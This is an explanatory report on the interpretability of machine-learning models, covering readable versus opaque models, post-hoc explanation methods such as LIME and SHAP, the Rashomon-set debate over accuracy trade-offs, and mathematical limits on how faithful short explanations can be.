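# Interpretability of machine-learning models: when it is attainable, how data choices affect it, and what technical explanation leaves unresolved

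## What it means for a model to be interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns its inputs into its output. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has worked out from past cases and applies to new ones. For example, it might take in the details of a loan application or a hospital record and return a prediction. Some models are short enough to fit on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers, and nobody can say how those numbers led to a particular result. The difference matters because lenders, judges and doctors act on the results, and the people affected may want to know what happened and whether they have grounds to object.

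Researchers have used the word "interpretable" loosely. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that it covered several distinct ideas and that few authors who called a model interpretable had said what they meant. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, still found no agreed definitions.

### How training produces a rule

Most models that feed into decisions about people come from supervised learning. A developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, such as fifty thousand old loans and whether each was repaid. Each case also has input variables, called features, such as the borrower's income, debts and payment history. A training algorithm searches for a rule whose predictions match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the developer tests that rule on cases not used in training. The lender then turns predictions into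 decisions by setting a cut-off, much as a spam filter discards every message whose spam score is above a set level.

This procedure doesn't require a rule that people can read. If ten thousand small, interlocking adjustments predict slightly better than a simple formula, the search selects the adjustments. The rule doesn't have to be sensible either. The published version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a photo collection in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier trained on it may label everything orange a basketball, and will still do well on held-out photos.

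A developer can train a model to be readable as well as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its field of use, that make it easier for people to understand. Training then minimises the average error plus a constant times a penalty for unreadability, such as the number of features in the rule. The larger the constant, the more error the developer accepts in exchange for a shorter rule. How often a shorter rule is actually less accurate is one of the main disputes in the field.

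### Models that people can read

An inherently interpretable model is simple or structured enough to serve as its own explanation. Three types are common for tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature. A points score adds up a few whole numbers and compares the total with a cut-off. Rudin and colleagues note that people in medicine and criminal justice use such scores because they can memorise them. A short decision tree asks a sequence of questions, and each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. A generalized additive model (GAM) has one curve per feature, such as risk plotted against age, and adds up the heights of the curves at the case's feature values.

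Typical opaque models are random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, and deep neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of weighted arithmetic. Large language models are deep neural networks.

Here is an invented points score for loans:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 3 |
| Debt above 40% of income | 2 |
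| Account younger than two years | 1 |
| **Refuse at** | **4 or more** |

An applicant who missed a payment eight months ago, owes 45% of annual income and has held the account for six years would score 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and the lender would refuse the application. Reducing the debt to 40% of income would remove two points and leave 3, which is low enough for approval. Waiting until the missed payment is more than a year old would instead remove three points and leave 2, which is also low enough.

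Three yes-or-no conditions allow only eight kinds of applicant, so a reader can check them all and see how the conditions combine, which is hard to see from the points. An applicant with no missed payment scores at most 3, so the lender never refuses anyone for debt and a young account alone. If there is a missed payment, either of the other conditions is enough for refusal. Debt carries twice as many points as account age, but at this cut-off the two have the same effect on the decision.

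### Three levels of interpretability

Lipton's strictest level is simulatability, which means a person can take the inputs and the model and work through every calculation in reasonable time. The loan score meets this standard easily. For other models, size matters more than type, and Lipton notes that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. A tree can also have thousands of branches while any one case passes through only a dozen, so an applicant could trace a single refusal without being able to survey the whole rule. Researchers who want trees to stay simulatable therefore limit their size. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its standard trees and also tests a method that searches for the smallest adequate tree.

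The next level down is decomposability, where each part of the model has a meaning that someone can put into words, even if nobody can hold the whole model in mind, as with a GAM with fifty curves. This level requires meaningful features, but even a part that looks self-explanatory can depend on what else is in the model. In Lipton's flu example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The two points for debt in the loan score are a milder case, since they mean little to a reader who doesn't know the cut-off.

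The weakest level is algorithmic transparency, where people understand only the training procedure. For a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Deep networks have no comparable guarantee. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes the opacity of what a network has learned from the opacity of how it learned it, and traces the second partly to properties that training shares with complex natural systems, such as sensitivity to starting conditions. Understanding the procedure may reassure an engineer who retrains the model every month, but it does little to help a refused applicant understand the decision.

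The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes a widely used scheme in which the levels are nested, so any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. That is usually true in practice, though Lipton's definitions don't guarantee it. For example, if the lender relabelled the three conditions V1, V2 and V3, outsiders could still do the sum without being able to say what it meant.

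### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

Suppose the lender replaces the score with a random forest of 1,000 trees and 200 features and, based on its output, again refuses the applicant. The forest's calculation is too large to do by hand. The lender can still use a separate method to probe the finished model and produce an account of its behaviour, called a post-hoc explanation. Two of the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

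*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that approximates a model near one case. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case, by deleting random words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and collects the opaque model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to these predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model uses only a handful of features, and its coefficients are the explanation. For a forest of 1,000 trees and 5,000 altered copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop.

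Such an explanation can be very useful because it can reveal flaws that a model's accuracy does not. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

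*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a feature attribution method that gives each feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction, before any of a person's features are known, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of assigning these numbers meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and a missing feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, that feature's number must not fall.

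In the loan example, suppose that 20% of applicants have missed a payment, 50% have debt above the limit and 30% have young accounts, all independently of one another. The score then refuses 13% of applicants overall. Revealing our applicant's high debt first raises the chance of refusal by 7 percentage points, from 13% to 20%. Revealing it straight after the missed payment raises the chance by 35 points, from 65% to 100%. Averaged over all six orders in which the three facts can be revealed, the high debt adds 26.5 points, the missed payment adds 64 and the long-held account subtracts 3.5. Added to the starting 13%, these contributions give the applicant's final 100% chance of refusal.

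An applicant who received those three numbers might well conclude that debt matters little, although paying it down is enough to reverse the refusal. The numbers correctly divide up the difference between this applicant and the average one, but the applicant wanted to know what to change. With 200 features the exact calculation is also infeasible, so software estimates the values, often by assuming that features vary independently, which income and debt rarely do.

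Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The loan score is its own explanation, so the match is perfect, which is why Lundberg and Lee say the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that no post-hoc explanation can be this faithful, because a completely faithful one would be identical to the model. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs and still be unfaithful. Rudin describes a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. A second model could reproduce most of its predictions from race, which is correlated with both, and so wrongly suggest that the first model uses race.

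Ribeiro and colleagues accept that full faithfulness is often impossible and ask only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the case being explained. That seems a fair standard for finding a fault like the newsgroup headers, where one clear example is enough. It is weaker support for telling a particular person why the lender said no, since that person cannot independently check the match. Rudin prefers to call such outputs summaries of predictions, which is a fair description of the SHAP numbers above.

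### Where opacity comes from

A model is opaque, or a black box, when people cannot follow its path from input to output. Size is only one possible reason. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) adapts a typology by Jenna Burrell that separates opacity caused by secrecy, by lack of specialised knowledge and by the model's complexity.

Even the three-line loan score is opaque to applicants if the lender keeps it secret. Companies may do this to protect a trade secret or to prevent applicants from gaming the rule. Disclosure removes this kind of opacity. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts consult on the risk of reoffending. Rost argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its logic if the company gave access.

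Disclosure is much less useful to readers who lack the training to use it. Draft legislation in New York City once focused on disclosing the source code of automated decision systems, but most people affected by such systems cannot understand source code, so someone with the right skills has to read it for them.

Even when both of these problems are solved, a model can be too complex to understand. Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too numerous and interdependent to inspect in practice. They list four properties that help keep a model understandable: its output changes steadily as an input changes, always moves in the same direction, makes no sudden jumps, and depends on few variables. Even experts may not understand a model that lacks all four. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that people competent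 to understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice because it has too many connections to examine.

It is also convenient for an institution to say that nobody can follow its model's inner workings. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against taking such claims at face value, since they can help decision-makers avoid accountability. Even when the claim is true, the institution can disclose what it trained the model to predict and on which data, and outsiders can learn a good deal from that.

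### Following a decision and judging it

The discussion so far has concerned how a model works, but a refused applicant may want to know why the decision is right. The loan score shows exactly how the decision was reached but offers almost no justification for it. It doesn't show why the limit is 40% and not 45%, or whether a payment missed during a hospital stay should count the same as any other.

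Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually cross this gap by intuition. High debt has an obvious connection to repayment, so they accept the rule as reasonable. Intuition fails when nobody can explain a pattern, and finding such patterns is much of the point of machine learning. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which shoes to advertise to people based on the fruit those people eat at breakfast. The rule is easy to read, but the connection between fruit and shoes is baffling. For judging such a rule, Selbst and Barocas recommend records of how the developers built the model, including the options they considered and rejected.

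Comprehensibility is whether a particular person, with their own knowledge and purpose, understands the model or the decision, so it can vary even when the model stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that a practitioner may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network, while a layperson may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. People also need explanations for different purposes. A loan applicant wants to know what to change, a loan officer wants to know whether the rule fits an unusual case, and a judge wants to know whether the lender may lawfully use the rule.

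This report covers which tasks allow a readable model without a loss of accuracy, how data choices made before training affect this, and why a readable model may still leave a decision incomprehensible to the people who make it, live with it or have to judge it.

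## When a simple model can match a complex one: the mathematical argument

Many people in machine learning believe that a readable model must predict less well than an opaque one. Breiman (2001) gave this view its best-known form in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Breiman gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and a random forest of 50 or 100 trees an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler explanations are better, and advised going for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

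In the tests behind those grades, the forest's advantage over the single tree varied by dataset. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the forest was wrong 3.4% of the time and the tree 12.4%. On diabetes records the error rates were 24.2% and 25.3%, so replacing the readable tree with the forest barely improved accuracy.

In the same article, Breiman observed that one dataset usually supports many different models with about the same error, a point critics later used against the article. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose 5 variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations typically come within 1% of the best one's error. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of one crime. He treated it mainly as a problem, because the variables that appear important differ from one equation to the next.

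In 2019 Rudin called the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She criticized a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that showed more accurate methods as always harder to explain. The chart was not based on data, and Rudin questioned whether it was fair to compare a tree algorithm from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) goes further, arguing that the Rashomon effect and the Occam dilemma generally cannot both hold for the same data, because if many different models are equally good, some of them are probably simple.

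Part of the disagreement is over which models count as "simple". Rudin takes Breiman to have meant linear models and trees built by CART, the 1984 algorithm, which relies on rules of thumb and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin also counts GAMs and fully optimised trees. A linear model must change its risk score by the same amount for each year of age, while a GAM can let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, wrote in a published comment to Breiman that such models had no accuracy problem. Hoadley's scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights, but Breiman replied that this was an exception.

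### Counting the good models

To test Rudin's argument, "many good models" needs a precise meaning. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the share of training cases that model f gets wrong, and let f* be the model with the lowest share. For a margin θ that the analyst chooses, the Rashomon set is

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

and the Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in it:

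ratio = size of R(F, θ) / size of F

If the best model is wrong on 25% of cases and θ is 0.01, every model with an error of at most 26% is in the set.

The loan score from the previous section has eight kinds of applicant, so only 2⁸ = 256 rules are possible. Suppose the eight kinds are equally common and each kind either always repays or never does. The best rule then makes no mistakes, and changing its answer for one kind adds 12.5 percentage points of error. With a generous margin of 10 points, only the best rule is in the set, and the ratio is 1/256. Now suppose that chance reverses 20% of the outcomes. Changing the answer for one kind raises the error within that kind from 20% to 80%, which adds only 7.5 points overall. The eight rules that differ from the best one in a single answer now fall within the margin, so the set has nine rules and the ratio is 9/256.

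*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises when the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, contains no interpretable model. The dispute is therefore about whether the set contains one.

### Why a large set should contain simple models

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set contains simple models. Each model can be pictured as a point, with models that give similar outputs close together. Some of these points are simple models, such as small trees among all trees. The proof assumes that every good complex model has a simple one within some distance δ. It also assumes that nearby models have similar loss, meaning the penalty for mistakes.

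Suppose we pack the Rashomon set with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball has a good complex model at its centre, so it must also contain a simple one. That simple model is accurate too, because the whole ball lies inside the set. If four balls fit, the set contains at least four simple, accurate models. A larger set can fit more balls and therefore contain more of these models.

The argument depends largely on the closeness assumption. If a step of length δ never worsens performance by more than the margin θ, the best complex model has an accurate simple neighbour, however small the set of good models is. The set's size matters more when simple models are thinly spread. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an admittedly artificial case, in which the simple class is a random sample from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 has at least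 a 99% chance of including a model that performs close to the best complex one. If only 0.1% are good, the same guarantee requires a sample of 5,156.

Real simple models are not a random sample. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) consider it reasonable to assume that complex models have simple ones close to them, because shallow trees can stand in for deeper ones. The general theorems that Semenova and colleagues collect are less encouraging. A model with ten distinct outputs can match any predicted probability to within 5 percentage points, but the groups of cases that share an output may have shapes too complicated to describe. If the groups must form a fixed grid, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of cells and d is the number of features. With ten features, halving that error takes 1,024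 times as many cells.

Lending or hospital data may be far from these worst cases, though Semenova and colleagues accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify. As an indirect check, they suggest running several standard algorithms on the dataset. If the algorithms reach about the same accuracy without overfitting, the dataset's Rashomon set may well be large, and searching for a readable model is worth the effort.

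### From noise to simpler models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. The argument starts from label noise, which is randomness or error in the outcome. For example, two people with identical records may leave prison on the same day, and one finds a job while the other is arrested again. The rest of the argument has four steps.

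First, noise raises the variance of the loss. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and noise flips each recorded outcome with probability 0.2, the model counts as wrong when it was right and the label flipped (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18), or when it was wrong and the label stayed the same (0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08), so its error rises to 26%. In general, with flip probability ρ, an error of L becomes (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ. If each case scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the variance of the loss is L(1 − L), which in this example rises from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.192.

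The formula also shows that noise narrows the gap between models. If a second model has a clean error of 15%, its error rises to 29% with noise, so its gap from the first model shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3. This kind of noise never changes which model is better, but it makes the difference harder to detect.

Second, higher variance worsens generalization, so performance on new cases falls further behind performance on the training cases. For N good models and n training cases, the shortfall is, with 95% probability, at most

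(2/3n) ln(N/0.05) + √((2σ²/n) ln(N/0.05))

where σ² is the largest variance among the good models. With 1,000 models and 1,000 cases, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.192 lifts this ceiling from about 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. A higher ceiling doesn't prove that the shortfall itself grows. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four real datasets, however, the shortfall of decision trees did grow.

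Third, an analyst who tests the model on held-out cases notices the problem and switches to a simpler class of models. The researchers simulated this analyst with cross-validation, a standard way to choose a model's complexity, and cross-validation selected shallower trees as the noise increased.

Fourth, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. A bad shallow tree can grow into many bad deeper trees but rarely into a good one, so each extra level adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for fully grown decision trees on yes-or-no features. The proof assumes that every leaf of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that some features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. It also requires fewer than 16 features for trees of depth two and fewer than 256 for depth three. Across 19 datasets, the share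 of good models fell as trees grew from depth 1 to 7 or as linear models went from one feature to four. The packing argument applies again in a simpler class with a larger share of good models, which suggests that even simpler models may be good enough.

The ratio can rise just because the class has shrunk, so a rising ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers avoided this problem in another experiment by keeping the class fixed. They flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets and counted the good trees of depth four. On average, the count rose with the noise. Even so, they say the connection between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments rather than tight theory.

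The four steps also depend on the analyst, who may skip validation or simply like complex models. Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, found a shorter route. Suppose the penalty for unreadability is λ for each leaf of a tree. On noisy labels, training then minimises (1 − 2ρ)L + ρ + λ × leaves. The constant ρ has no effect on which tree wins, and dividing the rest by 1 − 2ρ gives

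L + (λ / (1 − 2ρ)) × leaves

On average, training on noisy labels is equivalent to training on clean labels with a larger penalty per leaf. With λ = 0.01 and 20% noise, an extra leaf is worth keeping only if it reduces clean error by at least 1.67 percentage points, compared with 1 point when training with clean labels.

This holds for any class of models and any penalty on complexity, as long as labels flip uniformly at random and the loss counts mistakes. Unlike the four-step argument, it also gives a rough idea of how much simplification to expect. The analyst still has to include a complexity penalty. Boner and colleagues list eight reoffending and credit datasets on which decision trees with 4 to 10 leaves matched opaque models.

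### Noisy and noise-free tasks

Rudin claims that simple models can match complex ones on some prediction tasks, but not all. In the 2025 article, Rudin divides tasks by whether the features determine the outcome. Whether a picture contains a chair can be determined from the picture itself, so image recognition is nearly noise-free, and Rudin puts language in the same category. Very large neural networks far outperform simple models on these tasks. Reoffending, loan default and many medical outcomes depend partly on events that haven't happened yet, and in Rudin's view complex networks have no advantage there because there is little further signal for them to find.

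Breiman's own results fit this division fairly well. The datasets on which the forest was much more accurate than the single tree include letters and handwritten digits, and the two were nearly tied on diabetes. But on a dataset of glass samples, the forest was wrong 22.0% of the time and the single tree 30.4%, so a high error rate doesn't guarantee that a simple model will match a complex one. Part of that gap may arise because CART, the algorithm used to build the single tree, often fails to find the best one.

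Noise also depends on which variables the data include. Breiman described it as the effect of unmeasured variables, so an outcome becomes less noisy when a hospital adds a decisive blood test to its records. A new measurement can therefore move a task across Rudin's boundary even if the process that produces the outcome stays the same.

Some noise-free tasks are easy for almost any method. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose classes lie far apart. Label noise can hide a complex model's advantage if it is small, but not if it is large. Semenova and colleagues cite noise rates of 8% to 38.5% in real datasets, and several of the studies behind that range concern images, a field in which deep networks dominate. According to the noise formula, if 20% of labels are flipped, a network that is 30 points better on clean labels is still 18 points better on the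 noisy ones.

### How much of a trade-off remains

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how each side of the dispute can be right. They treat interpretability as a constraint that limits training to part of a larger class of models. The trained model's error has two components. The approximation error is the lowest error any model in the allowed class could achieve, and restricting the class can never reduce it. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a worse model because the data are limited, and a smaller class often reduces it.

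Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible complex model has an error of 20% and the best possible readable model 21%. With only a thousand training cases, the complex model's error might be 4 points above its best and the readable model's 1 point above, giving errors of 24% and 22%. With a million cases, both models would come close to their best, and the complex model would be more accurate by about one point. Data on people are often scarce enough for the readable model to do better, but a large lender may well have enough for the complex model to do better. Whether one point matters depends on the margin θ, which can't be chosen mathematically.

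Recent defenders of the trade-off mostly make a narrower claim than Breiman did. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) argues that making a model readable fundamentally limits its expressivity, the range of patterns it can represent. Formulas that physicists choose by hand are easy to read but very restrictive, while transformers, the networks behind large language models, are very expressive but hard to read. Rudin could accept this, since lost expressivity reduces accuracy only if the task needs the missing patterns. The physics paper recommends the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough, and adds that the choice depends heavily on the problem. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes two opposing camps, although the comparison it cites,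 on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, found only a limited loss of accuracy.

Finite data, like noise, can lead to ties between models. *VAR* (2025) summarises theoretical work which found that, for any finite dataset, several models will inevitably be indistinguishably good. This supports the case for readable models, but it also means that more data can weaken that case.

### Finding a simple model and reading it

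One can prove that an accurate simple model exists without finding it. Finding the best sparse tree or points-based score can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which learning a short logical formula is intractable, even though learning a longer one that fits the same data is easy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, the algorithm that searches for optimal sparse trees took up to a hundred times as long as ordinary tree training.

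For many datasets that is still quick. Rudin and colleagues obtained a seven-leaf tree for credit risk in 8.1 seconds, with about the same accuracy as boosted trees and a neural network. Listing every good model is much harder. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) calls it generally intractable, though algorithms now exist for some classes of model, including sparse trees. The same study examines a drawback of having many good models, since equally accurate ones can give different predictions for the same defendant.

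In these theorems, a "simple" model is one from a smaller or less flexible class, and it need not be readable. A polynomial of degree 9 counts as simpler than one of degree 20, though few people could read either. Dziugaite and colleagues leave it to people to decide which models are interpretable, and allow that the same function may be readable in one written form but not in another. The proofs support readable models only after someone has decided which models are readable and shown that those models come close enough to the complex ones.

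Explaining an opaque model after training is a noise-free task, even when the original task was noisy, because the explanation has to match the model's own outputs instead of the original labels. Rudin and colleagues conclude that this will generally bring back the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. For example, a seven-leaf tree may predict loan defaults as well as a forest of 1,000 trees but reproduce the forest's predictions poorly.

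## Mathematical limits on explaining a complex model

Researchers have tried to prove how much a short explanation of a complex model must lose. Two results apply to all explanations, and two apply only to methods such as SHAP that give each feature a number. Most of the proofs are short, so what the results mean in practice depends largely on their assumptions.

### Explanations much simpler than the model

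Comparing the length of an explanation with that of a model requires a measure that doesn't depend on how either is written. Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that does a given job, such as printing a text or computing a model's output for every input. A million repetitions of "01" fill hundreds of pages, but a one-line program can print them, so their complexity is low. For a record of two million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the record that can print it. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, but the length of any working program is an upper limit.

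File size is therefore a poor guide to a model's complexity. A forest of 1,000 trees may take up many megabytes and still happen to make the same decisions as the three-line loan score. A short and perfectly faithful explanation of the forest then exists, although people may not be able to find it.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that stands in for the model f, and measures the complexity of each by the length of its shortest program. If g is less complex than f by more than a fixed constant, the two must give different outputs for at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the short program for g would also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its shortest program, which is impossible.

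The theorem is a more exact version of Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations, because it allows for an explanation that is a shorter way of writing the same function. But it guarantees only one disagreement between the explanation and the model, so an explanation that was wrong about one applicant in ten million would be consistent with it. Rao also gives a lower bound on the largest error, equal to the smallest possible difference between two outputs. This bound is one wrong answer for yes-or-no decisions, but zero for probabilities, which can differ by arbitrarily small amounts.

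The proof shows that there is some error for a sufficiently complex model, but not that the error is large enough to matter. This weakens Rao's conclusion that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once.

Some functions have no short explanation, even a rough one. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible applicants. Suppose someone made a rule by tossing a coin to decide each applicant's outcome. There are far more such rules than short programs, so most of these rules can't be approximated by a short program. Rao's counting argument implies that every explanation shorter than about 189,000 bits would almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the possible applicants. (Rao states a limit of nearly a million bits, but the calculation doesn't support it.) Trained models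 are very different from coin-toss rules, though. A coin-toss rule would be useless for lending, since one applicant's outcome would give no information about a similar applicant's.

Rao's other main result is that an explanation of the model's behaviour near one case can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model. Rao assumes that outputs don't change too abruptly, so that moving a distance r in the space of features changes the output by at most L × r. If L × r is no more than the accepted error, a single number, the output at the centre, describes the whole neighbourhood well enough. To cover the full space, Rao divides it into a grid of boxes and stores one number for each. With ten features scaled to run from 0 to 1, L = 1 and an accepted error of 0.05, one number is enough within a distance of 0.05 of a single case, while the full grid needs 32 slices per feature, or 32¹⁰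 boxes, which is about a million billion.

The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because the grid works for any sufficiently smooth model and a particular model may need far less. A linear model with ten features needs only 11 numbers for the whole space. Real cases also tend to occupy a small part of the space, and Rao shows that the grid then needs to cover only that part. If data with 1,000 features lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent in the grid's size is 10 instead of 1,000.

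Rao also states that a local explanation stays short in larger neighbourhoods, growing only with the logarithm of their size, but the proof works only for small ones. In a larger neighbourhood, the program again has to divide the space into many pieces and store a value for each. In a small neighbourhood a single number is enough, but it may be of little use. "People very similar to you have about a 62% chance of approval" is short and accurate, but the applicant can't learn from it what to change.

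### When the output itself is complex

In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the task calls for complex outputs, the model performs well, its explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. Shortness serves as a proxy for interpretability because people cannot read an explanation beyond a certain length, though a short one may also be unreadable.

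"Completely faithful" has a strict meaning here. A fixed computer program must be able to take the explanation and calculate the probability that the model gives to every possible output, to any desired precision. Let x be the input, y the correct output and Q(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y. The model's surprise at the correct output is s = −log₂ Q(y | x), which is small when the model predicts well. Let ℓ be the length of the explanation in bits, and let C(y | x) be the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Then

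s + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. In words, the surprise plus the length of the explanation, with a small allowance, cannot fall below the complexity of the correct output by more than a constant.

The proof uses the explanation as part of a program that outputs y. Because the explanation is completely faithful, a computer can recover the model's probabilities from it. A standard coding method then gives short codes to likely outputs and long codes to unlikely ones, so the code for y takes about s bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce y, so their combined length can't be much less than that of the shortest program for y. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends.

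Suppose the shortest program for the right answer to a prompt is 10,000 bits long and the model's surprise is 1,000 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation must be at least 8,974 bits long. At 7 bits per character, that is 1,282 characters of plain English text, or about a minute of reading. For an image with a complexity of 5 million bits and a surprise of 1 million, the explanation needs about 571,000 characters, or about seven hours of reading.

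An output's complexity is never much greater than its length, so the inequality never requires an explanation of one output to be much longer than the output. Suzuki and Wang point out that a model's full list of weights is a completely faithful explanation that nobody can read. A small language model with a billion weights takes up 16 billion bits, while a person reading day and night would read about 4 billion bits a year. But the inequality doesn't rule out a much shorter explanation.

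The lower bound on an explanation's length is strongest when a model has stored information that the input doesn't contain. If a model can recite a random 10,000-digit code on request, the surprisal of its output is close to zero, and a faithful explanation of the answer has to contain the code. When the model produces its output by chance, the surprisal is high and may account for all of the output's complexity, in which case the explanation has no minimum length.

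Suzuki and Wang also prove that a model with a short explanation can perform almost as well as the best possible one, even when the true probabilities in the task are extremely complex. Their inequality therefore measures the complexity of the outputs rather than that of the true probabilities.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Most decisions that concern lenders and courts have a much simpler output than a text or an image. A lender's model may output only "approve" or "refuse". A program that prints one fixed word is very short, whatever the application contains, so C(y | x) is at most a small constant. The inequality then gives no useful minimum length for the explanation, even if the model has billions of weights. Suzuki and Wang don't discuss this case, but it follows from their result.

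The bound can apply again when one explanation has to cover many decisions. For example, a model's decisions on 10,000 applications can be treated as a single output. If the model always gives the same answer to the same application, its decisions have zero surprise under the model. If no short program can compute those decisions from the applications, a faithful explanation would need about 10,000 bits, or some 1,400 characters. If a seven-leaf tree reproduces them all, their complexity is low and a short explanation is possible. The length of a faithful explanation therefore depends on the pattern of decisions and can't be determined from the number of weights in the model.

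Suzuki and Wang conclude that governance of AI should assume that explanations are never completely faithful. That assumption is sensible for a chatbot or an image generator but too broad for lending or bail, where an institution may be able to use a readable model instead. They accept that complete faithfulness may be possible where people will use a simpler substitute and accept its performance. The earlier mathematical results indicate that such a substitute may lose little or no accuracy on noisy tabular data.

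### What feature attributions can fail to reveal

SHAP avoids long explanations by giving only one number per feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use such numbers to tell whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the output, and whether the output responds to that feature at all. An applicant deciding whether to pay off a debt needs the first answer, and a hospital checking whether a model relies on a watermark in its X-rays needs the second.

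Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature curves, each feature gets the number it would get if its curve were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a comparison case to the actual one.

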